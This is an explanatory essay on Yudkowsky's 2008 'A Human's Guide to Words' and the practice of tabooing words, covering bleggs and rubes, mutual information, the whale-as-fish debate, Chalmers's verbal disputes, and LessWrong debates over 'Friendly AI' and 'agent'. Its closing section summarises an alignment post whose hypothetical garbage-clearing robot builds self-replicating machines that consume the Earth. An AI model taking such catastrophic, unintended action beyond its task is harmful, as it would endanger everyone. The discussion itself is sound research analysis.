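# Yudkowsky's "A Human's Guide to Words" and the practice of tabooing ambiguous words

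## The 2008 essays and their account of how words mislead

*A Human's Guide to Words* is a series of 28 short essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published in February and March 2008. It is about how words can harm reasoning. People argue about a label when they meant to argue about the world, or they draw a conclusion from a definition when only evidence could support it. The series is best known for the remedy of tabooing a word, which means avoiding the word and its synonyms for the length of a discussion and describing what one meant by it instead. The remedy rests on a theory of what words are for, which takes up most of the essays.

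Ambiguous words cause two problems that are easy to confuse, equivocation and verbal disputes. Equivocation, which one person can commit alone, is an argument that uses a word in two senses and only seems to work because the shift goes unnoticed. A textbook example is "a feather is light; what is light cannot be dark; so a feather cannot be dark". The first premise is true if "light" means "not heavy" and the second if it means "pale", but no single meaning makes both true, and the conclusion is false because crows have dark feathers. A verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement that arises because people mean different things by a word, as when they argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Both sides may be reasoning well, and both may be right.

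Yudkowsky wrote the essays for the group blog Overcoming Bias. According to the history of LessWrong on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the blog started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. He closed the series on 6 March 2008 with "37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong", a list of errors that also serves as an index to the other essays. LessWrong, the forum where most people now read them, did not yet exist. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, a test version of the site was running in early 2009 without any of the old posts, and ordinary users were posting from 5 March. Yudkowsky's daily essays then became the site's initial content and, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, later went into an edited volume, *Rationality: A-Z*.

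### Bleggs and rubes

The theory starts with someone who has drawn 11 blue eggs and 8 red cubes from a barrel, and calls the blue eggs "bleggs" and the red cubes "rubes". She reaches in again, feels an egg shape, and thinks "a blegg". She has not seen the object's colour, but has guessed from the eleven earlier eggs that this one is blue too. It is probably a good guess, but it does not feel like one, because "blegg" implies the colour as well as the shape. Had she thought "this egg is probably blue", she would have known that she was making a prediction that could be wrong.

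The guess works because the objects in the barrel form two clusters. A cluster is a group of things that share many properties, so seeing some of the properties lets you predict the others. Yudkowsky's *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* describes this geometrically, using a space with one dimension for every characteristic an object can have. Each object is a single point in this space, so a 70-gram robin sits at 70 on an axis that measures mass in grams. Similar things lie close together. On this account, a word refers to a region where many points lie close together, and its dictionary definition is only a rough guide to finding that region.

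This explains why clever counterexamples to definitions so often miss the point. Plato's followers are said to have defined a human as a featherless biped, and to have added "with broad nails" after Diogenes produced a plucked chicken. The addition was unnecessary because listeners surely already knew which cluster the phrase referred to. The mistake is to reason as though the two or three properties in the definition were all that humans have in common.

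In *Disguised Queries* the same objects come down a conveyor belt in a factory, and a new worker has to sort them into two bins. Bleggs turn out to be furry, flexible and opaque as well as blue and egg-shaped; rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Eventually the worker learns why anybody bothers. Bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, and the factory wants the metals. It is tempting to conclude that "blegg" really means "object containing vanadium". But only about 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. (For purple bleggs the vanadium figure is 95%, for hard ones 92%.)

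The 2% of bleggs that contain palladium look like any other blegg until a scanner detects the metal. They belong in the rube bin, because the objects are sorted for their metal. But almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, almost no rubes do, and bleggs with palladium glow about as often as bleggs with vanadium. Anyone guessing whether one of these objects will glow should therefore treat it as a blegg. People have a reason to ask whether it is a blegg only if they want to find something out, and the answer depends on what that is.

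Yudkowsky's everyday example is the claim that atheism is a religion. He suspects that people who say this are really arguing that atheists reason no better than believers, or that atheism is no less likely to lead to violence. Someone in such an argument usually turns to a dictionary, but a dictionary cannot settle these questions about atheists.

Suppose everything about an object is known: it is blue, egg-shaped, furry, flexible and opaque, it glows, and it contains palladium. Many people will still feel that there is a question of whether it is a *blegg*. People likewise argued over whether Pluto was a planet when its size and orbit were no longer in doubt. Yudkowsky traces this feeling to the way a brain might store categories. A neural network could connect every property directly to every other, but seven properties would take 21 connections, and the number grows with the square of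 the number of properties. Connecting each property to one central unit takes only seven. The central unit stands for "blegg", and observed properties raise or lower its activation. That activation can stay intermediate even when every property is settled, and the person experiences this as an unanswered question about the object, although nothing in the object corresponds to it.

The network is a conjecture about brains, which the essays offer as an explanation without experimental evidence. The logical point doesn't depend on this conjecture. If every property is known, the label doesn't change any prediction, whatever causes the feeling that it does.

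Critics on social media have called the series a reinvention of twentieth-century philosophy. In *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, Reason (2021) describes offering bounties for clear precedents and then finding that Yudkowsky had cited many of them himself, including the pragmatists Charles Peirce and William James and the founder of "general semantics", Alfred Korzybski. Other precedents include Ludwig Wittgenstein's 1953 argument that the things we call by one name may share only overlapping resemblances, and the theory of categories built around typical members that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. Reason concludes that the question of originality is largely subjective. That seems fair for the idea of clusters, which clearly draws on earlier work, but the essays add an attempt to explain in terms of probability when a word is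 worth having.

### The test for a useful word

Anyone can name anything, but we have a word for "human" and none for most other combinations of properties. *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* argues that a short word for a combination is useful only when the combination turns up more often than chance would produce. Let P(x) and P(y) be the probabilities of two properties, and P(x,y) the probability of finding both in one thing. If the properties are unrelated, then P(x,y) = P(x)P(y), and seeing one gives you no evidence about the other. If P(x,y) is larger than P(x)P(y), each property is evidence for the other, and a word for the pair carries information.

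Mutual information puts a number on this. It relies on entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits; roughly, it is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find out the state of something. The mutual information of X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. Yudkowsky's example has X in one of eight equally likely states and Y in one of four. Separately they take three questions and two. But suppose that X and Y are always both odd or both even. Then whoever has learned X has already ruled out half the possibilities for Y, four questions settle the pair, and the mutual information is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 bit.

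If the 19 draws reflect the true proportions, an object in the barrel has a probability of 11/19, or about 0.58, of being an egg and the same probability of being blue. If shape and colour were unrelated, blue eggs would make up about 34% of the objects, but they make up 58%. Shape and colour each have an entropy of about 0.98 bits, and because shape completely determines colour, their joint entropy is also 0.98 bits. Their mutual information is therefore 0.98 + 0.98 − 0.98 = 0.98 bits, just short of the one-bit maximum for a property with two possible values, which makes "blegg" a very good word for that barrel.

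As the opposite case, Yudkowsky invents the word "wiggin" for a person with green eyes and black hair, and stipulates that the two features are uncorrelated. The joint entropy is then the sum of the separate entropies and the mutual information is zero, so knowing one feature doesn't help anyone guess the other. He calls such a word a lie and then, more mildly, an error, because he thinks that whoever introduces a word implies it will help the listener infer something.

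Even if green eyes and black hair don't predict each other, the two together might predict something else, such as a taste for ketchup. "Wiggin" could then be a useful word, although one would have to observe both features before applying it. Rejecting the word therefore also requires showing that the pair predicts nothing further. Commenters on the essays soon raised an awkward case, in which a man happens to be attracted to women with green eyes and black hair, so the combination predicts his reaction. Some readers thought that this made the word legitimate, but the man who had raised the case insisted that his taste was a fact about him and not about the women.

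### Thirty-seven errors

Most of the entries on Yudkowsky's closing list fall into five overlapping kinds. Some are attempts to settle a fact by definition, such as the argument that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock because humans are mortal by definition. If that argument worked, we could save Socrates by redefining "human". A variant exploits a word's connotations. The dictionary defines "wiggin" only by eye and hair color, but everyone associates the word with crime. A speaker points out that a man has green eyes and black hair, concludes that he is a wiggin, and warns everyone to watch the silverware. This is very close to equivocation, because the speaker uses the dictionary definition to classify the man as a wiggin, then relies on the word's connotations to imply that he is a thief.

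Another group of errors comes from forgetting that categories are clusters, with typical members and doubtful ones. A third involves arguing about a label when a different question matters, or when both sides already understand each other. A fourth involves words that hide a difference. For example, a detective knows that Carol wore red last night and that Carol has black hair, but it does not occur to him that there may be two Carols. Equivocation belongs in this group, since it also treats two things as one because they share a name.

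The remaining kind is the badly drawn boundary. Yudkowsky's most contentious claim here is that a definition can be wrong, although most people who have learned that words are conventions conclude that it cannot. The last error on his list is "I can define a word any way I like." He compares the person who says this to a driver speeding over thin ice who feels free to turn the steering wheel to any angle because none seems special. His standard example is a list of fish that reads salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout. Yudkowsky holds that dolphins do not belong on the list and that the person who wrote it made a mistake, even if someone protests that a list is only a list.

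### Whether a definition can be wrong

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of LessWrong's early regular contributors, argued nearly the opposite in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a time traveller who tells King Solomon that a whale is a *behemah*, the Hebrew word for animals like cows and sheep, and not a *dag*, the word for fish. Solomon replies that a *dag* is a finned creature that swims in the sea. He has to decide which ministry will handle whale oil, and the Ministry of Dag has the ships, so the whale's tiny hairs don't matter to him. Alexander sides with the king, arguing that whether whales are fish, unlike whether they have hair, is not a matter of fact.

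Alexander compares categories to national borders. Turkey kept a few square metres around a tomb deep inside Syria, which is odd, but nobody would call it factually incorrect. Similarly, a category of "fish" made up of herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid because it would serve nobody's purposes, but it would not be false. Alexander uses this argument to answer people who say that calling a transgender man a man asserts a falsehood. He argues that sorting people by the gender they identify with instead of by their chromosomes redraws a boundary, and that sparing people great distress is a good enough reason to redraw one.

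Zack Davis replied to Alexander in April 2019 with *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, which quotes Alexander's phrases without naming him. In a later post, *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context*, Davis called it a "stealth reply" and said that disputes over gender had prompted it. Davis thinks that a sentence such as "trans women are women" has to be argued on the evidence and cannot be made true by definition. The 2019 essay uses only dolphins, numbers and job titles as examples.

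Davis concedes that ancient sailors had reason to want a word for finned swimming things, and that the word worked because evolution has given dolphins and fish similar bodies. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly guess that they have fins, but would be wrong to guess that they lay eggs, as 97% of known fish species do. Dolphins therefore cluster with fish when we compare body shape and habitat, and with mammals when we compare anatomy and descent, and both clusters are real. Our values may determine which properties we attend to, but not which properties occur together. Davis claims that a boundary is wrong unless it captures some statistical structure in the world, not that each word has only one correct boundary.

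Yudkowsky also argues against the idea that people can redefine a word without consequence. Suppose "Foo" names a cluster of things centred on the coordinates (1, 2, 3), and someone stretches it to cover a second cluster centred on (2, 4, 6). When they see a thing whose first coordinate is 2, they call it "Foo" but still predict 4 and 6 for the others. If they were reasoning from the enlarged category, they would predict its averages, 3 and 4.5. So they are still reasoning from the old categories and have changed only the word they use.

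Davis's job-title example shows the effect on everyone else. In his model, a third of jobs have high pay, high authority and a grand title, and the other two thirds have none of these. An applicant can therefore infer the pay from the title, and the mutual information between the two is 0.918 bits. Employers, meaning to be kind, then give grand titles to half of the bad jobs and change nothing else. The mutual information drops to about 0.25 bits. Even applicants who know exactly what the employers did are worse off than before, because half of the grand titles now go with low pay. Davis proposes adding a 38th error to Yudkowsky's list, which is drawing a boundary by a few chosen properties and leaving out others that matter.

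Other writers have defended calling whales fish on different grounds. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2021 that "fish" naturally means all swimming creatures, including dolphins. Davis responded with *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*. *Are Whales Fish?*, an academic essay published under that title by the MIT Press Reader, argues that usage settles the question, so whales were fish for as long as ordinary speakers counted them as fish, and stopped being fish once educated people became confident that they were not.

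Alexander and Davis disagree less about whales than they seem to. Solomon's *dag* easily passes Davis's test, since living in the sea predicts fins and that hunters will need a boat. Alexander later added a note to his essay (in December 2019, according to Davis) saying that people should worry about their definitions and that the territory usually leaves only a few plausible ones. Whether the category of herring and asteroids is "stupid" or "wrong" looks like a verbal dispute about the word "wrong".

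Alexander and Davis disagree about whether a person's distress over a word is a reason to move its boundary when the word will then predict less. Mutual information can measure how many bits such a move loses, but not whether the loss is worth accepting, and to that extent Alexander is right that the choice depends on what we want. Davis's job titles are a strong reply to anyone who thinks nothing is lost, though the loss is smaller if a second word takes over the old meaning. Alexander welcomes such a second word, and praises people who separate "sex" from "gender" for their precision. Davis says he could live with several senses of "woman" if speakers were free to say which one they meant, as they are when they ask for water and somebody brings them ice. He complains that in this case many people will not let them.

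## How to taboo a word, and when that settles a dispute

Tabooing a word postpones any argument about what the word should cover. Yudkowsky took the name from Hasbro's party game Taboo, in which a player must get a partner to guess the word on a card without saying it or any of the five related words printed with it. The forbidden words for "baseball" might include "bat" and "pitch". In *Taboo Your Words*, one of the February 2008 essays, he describes baseball as a group conflict in which people whack a spheroid with a long wooden cylinder and then run between four safe positions.

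A good player of the party game would just describe baseball as "what the Yankees play". Yudkowsky's version rules out such shortcuts because its purpose is to make people think about what happens on the field. Whoever taboos a word has to describe what someone could observe, or the mechanism that produces it, without using an unlisted synonym or coining an equivalent label. In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, Yudkowsky compares coining a new label to renaming the cities on a map when the point was to zoom in.

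### The tree and the hemlock

In *Disputing Definitions*, Albert and Barry argue over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in an empty forest. Albert says it does because the trunk sends vibrations through the air when it hits the ground, while Barry says it doesn't because nobody hears anything. They trade insults and then open Merriam-Webster, where each finds a definition that supports him. They agree on practically everything that happens in the forest but still feel that they disagree.

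Each man has a membership test for "sound", which is the check he actually uses to decide whether the word fits. Albert checks for acoustic vibrations and Barry checks for an auditory experience. If they taboo "sound" and state their tests instead, Albert says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it produces no auditory experience. Both statements are true, and each man can accept the other's. If they then disagreed about "acoustic vibrations", they could taboo that too and talk about pressure waves in a material, then replace "wave" with the wave equation.

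In the second example, Albert and Barry both call Socrates human, but Albert counts someone as human if they would die after drinking hemlock, and Barry if they would survive it. They seem to agree until they taboo the word and find that they expect different things to happen when Socrates drinks, so one of them is wrong. Tabooing a word ended their dispute about the tree, but here it reveals a disagreement that neither man knew about.

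### Why not just define the word?

When Albert says that people have free will and Barry says that they don't, most philosophers would advise them to define "free will". Yudkowsky would have them describe what people have or lack without using the phrase. He also forbids "choose", "act", "decide", "determined", "responsible" and their synonyms. Without this wider ban, they might naturally start with "the ability to choose one's own actions", but anyone puzzled about free will is likely to be just as puzzled about choosing.

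Defining a word also lets people keep fighting over whose definition is right. By the end of their argument about the tree, Albert thinks Barry is trying to sneak in his own definition of "sound", and sees himself as defending the standard one. Neither has to back down if both stop using the word. Yudkowsky admits that tabooing a word takes more effort than defining it, but he thinks it works far better.

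The technique can also help one person thinking alone. Yudkowsky's example is a student who goes to "school" to get an "education" that ends in a "degree". Without those words, the student might notice that school consists of sitting next to bored teenagers and listening to familiar material, that the degree is a piece of paper, and that the education consists of forgetting everything after the test. Because people say that everyone who attends classes is "getting an education", whether or not they learn anything, a student who wanted to learn can easily go on for years without asking whether they are learning.

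The example also shows a risk that Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. Someone who replaces a word with details has to choose the details, and can imply a judgment through that choice as easily as through the word. "Sitting next to bored teenagers" is hardly neutral, and a student who enjoyed the same classes could describe them just as truthfully and make them sound worthwhile.

### Do people notice when they mean different things?

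The technique would matter less if speakers usually noticed such differences unaided. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, using 1,799 American participants recruited online. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten US politicians. Each participant saw a single target, such as "finch", and chose which of two others, such as a whale or a penguin, was more similar to it. Everyone judged all 36 pairs twice, and each time also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

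Participants repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing at random. But on a typical question, two people picked at random were about as likely to disagree as to agree. Marti and colleagues sorted people who answered alike into groups, using a statistical model that is weighted toward a small number of groups and allows for people's inconsistency. This produced between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. From these results they estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the wider population.

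Participants were largely unaware of this. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, and most thought they were in the majority even when practically nobody shared their answer. Their estimates reliably rose only on questions where agreement was above about 80%.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. The model found similar numbers of groups, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were split over whether seals are graceful.

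That last result suggests some caution about what the researchers measured, since two people can disagree about the grace of seals and still pick out exactly the same animals as seals. The experiments show stable differences in what people associate with a word, which may not be differences in how they decide what the word applies to. The researchers note that people may instead have differed over the adjectives. The evidence of overconfidence is more useful here. Although it concerns similarity judgements, people who assume that others share those judgements may well assume the same about what "sound" means.

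### Chalmers's method of elimination

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a four-step test that uses almost the same technique. He calls it the method of elimination.

1. Bar the disputed word, along with any words that both sides accept as synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and whose settlement would settle at least part of the original dispute.
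3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and the two sides can argue about the new sentence instead. If the new dispute also looks verbal, repeat the procedure on the words in it.
4. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was verbal, unless the two sides have simply run out of words for stating it.

Suppose two people disagree about whether O.J. Simpson, the American football star acquitted in 1995 of killing his ex-wife, is a murderer. Without the word "murderer", they can still disagree about whether he cut her throat with a knife, so their dispute is about what happened. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet would struggle to find anything left to disagree about without the word "planet".

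The question of how astronomers ought to use the word "planet" remains. Chalmers regards this as a real question about language, and he borrows Peirce's name for such questions, "the ethics of terminology". They can matter a great deal. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal question, but the answer can change how a community regards the act. Alexander and Davis are partly arguing about a question of this kind. Tabooing "woman" could help them state what they agree on about people's bodies and identities, but it could not settle what the word should mean.

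Chalmers has a shortcut for questions of the form "What is X?", called the subscript gambit. For example, one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They drop the word "freedom", call these freedom-1 and freedom-2, and look for a disagreement about either of them. If they disagree about whether people need freedom-2 to be morally responsible, they have found a clearer question to argue about. If they agree that freedom-1 brings a limited kind of responsibility and that freedom-2 would bring a stronger kind, they had been arguing about a word.

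Whether a dispute about free will is merely verbal can depend on which philosophers are having it. Chalmers suggests that P.F. Strawson and his son Galen really disagreed about responsibility, while J.J.C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may have differed only over what to call "free will".

Yudkowsky's rule against new labels is aimed at labels that replace the old one and are just as vague. The gambit seems to break this rule, as does his suggestion in *Disputing Definitions* that Albert and Barry use the invented words "alberzle" and "bargulum" for their two senses of "sound". But having two labels at least keeps the two senses apart. This helps only people who already know roughly what the senses are, so someone who has never managed to say what they mean by "freedom" gains nothing by calling it freedom-1.

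Some people will accept everything said about freedom-1 and freedom-2 and still insist on asking which one is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that they can find out how their community uses the word, or which concept people ordinarily have in mind, but that nothing else depends on the answer.

### Where the words run out

The exception in the fourth step matters most in ethics. Suppose a follower of Kant thinks an act is right if it respects certain duties, and a consequentialist thinks it is right if it has the best consequences. They bar "right" and find they disagree about what people ought to do. "Ought" is nearly a synonym, so they bar it too. Eventually they have no moral words left, and they agree on every other fact about the act. By the ordinary rule their dispute would be verbal, but Chalmers thinks it clearly might not be. "Ought" may express what he calls a bedrock concept,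 one so basic that nobody can restate disputes about it in simpler words.

His other main example is whether mice are conscious. Two people could agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, and still disagree about whether there is anything it is like to be a mouse. The available substitutes for "conscious", such as "has experiences", only restate the question.

People could use this exception to avoid the test in any dispute, by calling a favourite concept bedrock. Chalmers says that they may use it only rarely. If two people agree on everything about a vehicle that they can state without the word "car" or a synonym, and still argue about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word. But he has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock. The paper includes concepts of space and time among the candidates, but in the slides for a talk, *Verbal Disputes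 and Philosophical Progress*, he doubts that they are bedrock. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, denied that the concept of consciousness is bedrock, because he held that no real question about consciousness remains once we know what a mind can do. So the method often replaces one dispute with another about which concepts are bedrock, which can be just as hard to settle.

Yudkowsky makes no such exception. A reader of *Taboo Your Words* pointed out that "ought" and "consciousness" are the kind of label he tells people to do without, so he would apparently have to call some disputes verbal that Chalmers calls real. Another comment on the essay illustrates the problem with a dialogue about two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the results.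 If their supporters taboo "rational", they can agree on what each theory recommends in every case. But they would act differently when the recommendations conflict, which suggests that they still disagree.

When a dispute might be merely verbal, Chalmers proposes asking what depends on the answer. Nothing depends on whether the tree made a "sound", but how we may treat mice could well depend on whether they are conscious. This check is useful when two people can no longer state their disagreement, although people who think the question about mice is empty will not accept it as proof that the dispute is real.

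### Choosing the word, and having others to use

One reader objected that Albert and Barry, in Yudkowsky's example, might mean the same thing by "human" but different things by "hemlock". If one is thinking of the poisonous herb in the carrot family and the other of tea made from the conifer of the same name, the first is right to expect Socrates to die and the second is right to expect him to be fine. In that case the word to taboo was "hemlock", and the reader did not see how Yudkowsky was supposed to know that.

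He could find out by continuing. After tabooing "human", Albert and Barry still disagree about what the drink will do, and if each has to explain why, one will describe a poison and the other a tree. This works because they can see that they still disagree. People who appear to agree have no such prompt, though Chalmers notes that agreement can be verbal too. The participants in the study of animals and politicians, who assumed that most others shared their answers, would have had little reason to taboo anything.

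A commenter called NickiH pointed out that the description of baseball fits the British game of rounders equally well. Two people could define every word in it more and more precisely while thinking of different games, and discover this only when their expectations differed. NickiH asked how anyone is supposed to know when to stop defining. There is probably no general answer, but in a particular dispute people can usually stop once the remaining differences don't affect the question. If the question is whether the players need a bat, it does not matter that one person is thinking of rounders.

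Another reader objected that tabooing a word works only if people already share the meanings of enough other words, so it can help maintain a language but cannot create one. Chalmers makes the same point with an imaginary language whose only predicate is "tall". Its speakers could have a real disagreement about whether someone is tall, but they could not state it without that word. Adults arguing about a falling tree have plenty of other words whose meanings they share. People in a new field may have fewer, if they learned most of their technical terms together and are unsure of all of them.

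### How old the idea is

William James resolved a dispute of this sort in 1907. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and the question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that he does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. James said that once people make this distinction, they have nothing left to argue about.

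James's solution works only if somebody can name the two senses. Chalmers recommends eliminating a word partly because people often cannot say what they mean by it but can still do without it. A reader of *Taboo Your Words* thought the outright ban was the original part of Yudkowsky's proposal, and contrasted it with the approach of the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, who made contested terms more precise but kept them. Another reader traced subscripts to Korzybski. Reason adds S.I. Hayakawa, who also wrote on general semantics, to the sources that Yudkowsky openly cites.

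Critics have also called the essays a reinvention of logical positivism, whose supporters held that a claim about the world has meaning only if observation could count for or against it. Reason considers this a serious misreading, because Yudkowsky argues at length against the positivists' view of words and definitions. That defends his theory of concepts fairly, but his instruction to describe what one could observe does sound like positivism. Chalmers treats the positivists' doctrine as a special case of his own framework, one where only observational concepts are bedrock. Yudkowsky is less strict, since he also lets people describe hidden mechanisms.

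In Yudkowsky's defence, Reason notes that Chalmers put forward a "nearly identical" method several years after him. This is true of the published versions, since Yudkowsky's dates from 2008 and Chalmers's from 2011. But according to a footnote in Chalmers's paper, he had already applied the method in some detail in a talk at a 2005 conference on physicalism (roughly, the view that everything is ultimately physical). The slides, *65,536 Definitions of Physicalism*, include a "terminology test" in which the people in a dispute give up the disputed term, replace it with a separate term for each person's version, and see whether they can still state the issue.

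Yudkowsky writes that he had practised the skill for years before describing it, and there is no sign that he or Chalmers got it from the other. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asked how likely the essay was to have inspired Chalmers, and another answered 5%. That estimate was too high, given the 2005 talk.

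## Tabooing words in arguments about AI: "Friendly AI", "agent" and "alignment"

Yudkowsky's own AI example is about people who seem to agree. In *Taboo Your Words*, he guesses that at least half of any gathering of futurists would say that we will have "Artificial Intelligence" within thirty years, and would congratulate each other on their consensus. He would ask them to describe what they expect to see without using that phrase or words like "computers" or "think". One might expect a program that translates documents well, and another a machine that runs a laboratory. Without this exercise, they might not discover the difference for decades. The word "intelligence" alone could mean many things, since the AI researcher Shane Legg had compiled 71 definitions of it.

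### "Friendly AI"

Readers soon tried the technique on "Friendly AI", a term Yudkowsky had coined for, roughly, powerful AI that benefits people and does not harm them. In the comments on the essay, a reader called PK asked for an explanation of the term without using "Friendly" or a synonym. Michael Vassar answered that it was an optimization process that steers the universe toward "shared strong attractors in human high-level reflective aspiration". PK accepted "optimization process" and "human" but asked him to explain the rest in other words. Another reader pointed out that Vassar had assumed that human aspirations converge on something. Julian Morrison then offered a search for the reality in which humans "best prosper", and PK asked what that meant without "best" or "prosper".

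Yudkowsky confirmed that PK was using the technique correctly. PK invited him to explain the term himself, but he did not try to do so then. "Taboo isn't magic," he replied, and it can't take people across a gap of months in an hour, any more than it can teach calculus to someone who doesn't know algebra. PK accepted this as a reason for the delay, but wanted to see the explanation before being impressed.

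The comparison with calculus is only partly fair. Anyone with months to spare can use a textbook to check that calculus makes sense. Nobody in 2008 could specify a Friendly AI in that much detail, so PK had no way to tell whether the gap was in PK's education or in the theory. People with a hopelessly confused idea could give the same excuse.

A later commenter, Normal_Anomaly, took up PK's challenge and got further, replacing "shared strong attractors" with the goals that more than some percentage of humans would have at "reflective equilibrium". An agent has reached that state when, among other things, it cannot raise its expected utility by changing its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes. Someone quickly pointed out that an agent can always get a higher score by adding a constant to the rule, so Normal_Anomaly corrected the definition to have the agent's current rule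 do the scoring. Nobody could have found a mistake like that in "high-level reflective aspiration". But Normal_Anomaly left the percentage blank, and a large part of the moral question is how many people must share a goal before an AI pursues it for everyone.

By 2012 "Friendly AI" had a broad meaning and a narrow one. Yudkowsky had used it for any AI that reliably benefits people, while Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, used it for Yudkowsky's particular approach, which he contrasted with his own. In the narrow sense, a Friendly AI has a stable and desirable utility function. In *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012), the LessWrong user ChrisHallquist worried that people would switch between the two meanings instead of arguing for the narrow approach. Nearly everybody wants AI that benefits people, so a speaker could easily equivocate on "Friendly AI" and conclude that they should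 all want an AI with the right utility function. A speaker who tabooed the term would have to defend that conclusion.

One commenter, Phil Goetz, suspected that the term was vague on purpose, to win people's agreement before they knew what it meant. Another replied that the vagueness was unavoidable, arguing that anyone who knows exactly what "quicksort" means knows how to write that sorting program, so nobody could know exactly what "Friendly AI" meant before somebody had built one. Goetz answered that "Friendly AI" names what people want from the program, not the program itself. He seems to be right. Someone who has no idea how to sort a list by computer can still say that the numbers should come out in order, and PK had asked for that kind of description.

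### A standard request

LessWrong users were asking each other to taboo words almost from the start. A post called *Taboo "rationality," please* appeared on 15 March 2009, ten days after ordinary users began posting. Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to Yudkowsky's essay, including announcements for meetups in Washington and Brussels and *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), a list of proposed discussion norms by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The site's wiki page *Rationalist Taboo*, by Nesov, TheAncientGeek and Maxwell, compares the technique to what philosophers call "unpacking", which means expanding a doubtful term into its component concepts. The technique also spread beyond the site, for instance to Econlib's economics blog in *Taboo Your Words, Political Philosophy Edition*.

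The word "taboo" itself eventually caused a verbal dispute. One LessWrong user had claimed that an organisation which lasts for generations can't be very "weird", and another asked him to taboo that word. He objected that such a request applies to everyone in a conversation, so he could not comply alone. A commenter called gjm then searched the site for "can we taboo" and found only four uses outside that thread. Two were aimed at a single person who had just used the word, and the others were ambiguous. The small number is weak evidence of how common the practice is, because people can phrase the request in many other ways. The users spent far longer discussing "taboo" than "weird" before a moderator closed the thread and called the request "a pretty standard LessWrong request".

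### Alignment without agents

"Agent" is harder to give up than "Friendly AI", because many arguments about the dangers of AI start from it. In a typical argument, a powerful AI system is an agent that does whatever best serves its goal, so a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster. *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* (2019) tries to describe the danger without treating "agency", "goals" or "optimization" as basic. "Prosaic" alignment means aligning systems built with roughly the methods we already have, without a new theory of intelligence.

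The post treats machine learning as a search. Developers don't understand intelligence well enough to design it directly, but they have a great deal of computing power. They choose a large space of possible models and a test, and search the space until they find a model that passes. The post simplifies this by imagining that they draw models at random from a prior, a probability distribution that might favour simple models over complicated ones. If P(m) is the prior probability of a model m, and P(pass) is the total prior probability of all the models that would pass, then the probability of ending up with m is

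P(m | pass) = P(m) / P(pass)

if m passes the test, and zero if it doesn't. The test can cover only a small fraction of the situations in which people will use the model, and models that all pass it may behave very differently elsewhere. Alignment becomes the problem of choosing the space, the prior and the test so that the model also does what we want in situations that nobody tested.

The post uses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between two ways a model can fail. In a benign failure, it does something random or stupid that has little effect on the world. In a malign failure, it acts competently but not as anybody wanted, possibly with catastrophic results. Suppose developers simulate robot designs until one clears a garbage dump completely. When they release the robot, it clears the dump by building tiny self-replicating robots that eat the garbage and then the Earth.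 The robot's only knowledge is how to build these machines from rubbish. It is not generally intelligent, and the example does not require it to want anything.

Without any test, the search returns a random model, which will probably fail harmlessly everywhere. If the test is demanding but covers few cases, and the prior doesn't favour simple or general models, the search tends to find a model that handles those cases and fails harmlessly on most others. According to the post, machine-learning systems that worked well in 2019 had mostly learned a general solution to a limited task and failed harmlessly outside it. Malign failures become a risk when developers test for broader abilities and favour more general solutions. Developers would do the same things to make a model more reliable, so they need a way to encourage reliability without also encouraging malign failures.

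The post then reintroduces agency as an empirical hypothesis, H, about models that maximise expected utility. Such models score possible outcomes and choose the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. According to H, if the prior favours simple models strongly enough and the test covers a general enough range of situations, a large share of the models that pass will work this way internally. In Yudkowsky's terms, H implies that "agent" names a cluster: someone who sees a model succeed at very general tasks can predict that it has a goal and searches for ways to achieve it. If H is false, people who think only about agents may overlook dangers like the garbage robot.

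The weaker hypothesis, H′, is that developers can find at least one combination of space, prior and feasible test that mostly produces such models. They could then build AI only in that way, and theories about agents would apply to what they built. The author thinks either hypothesis would justify making agents the central topic in alignment, but suspects both may be false, because real systems have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about. Unlike H, H′ helps only if everyone who might build a dangerous system sticks to the chosen method.

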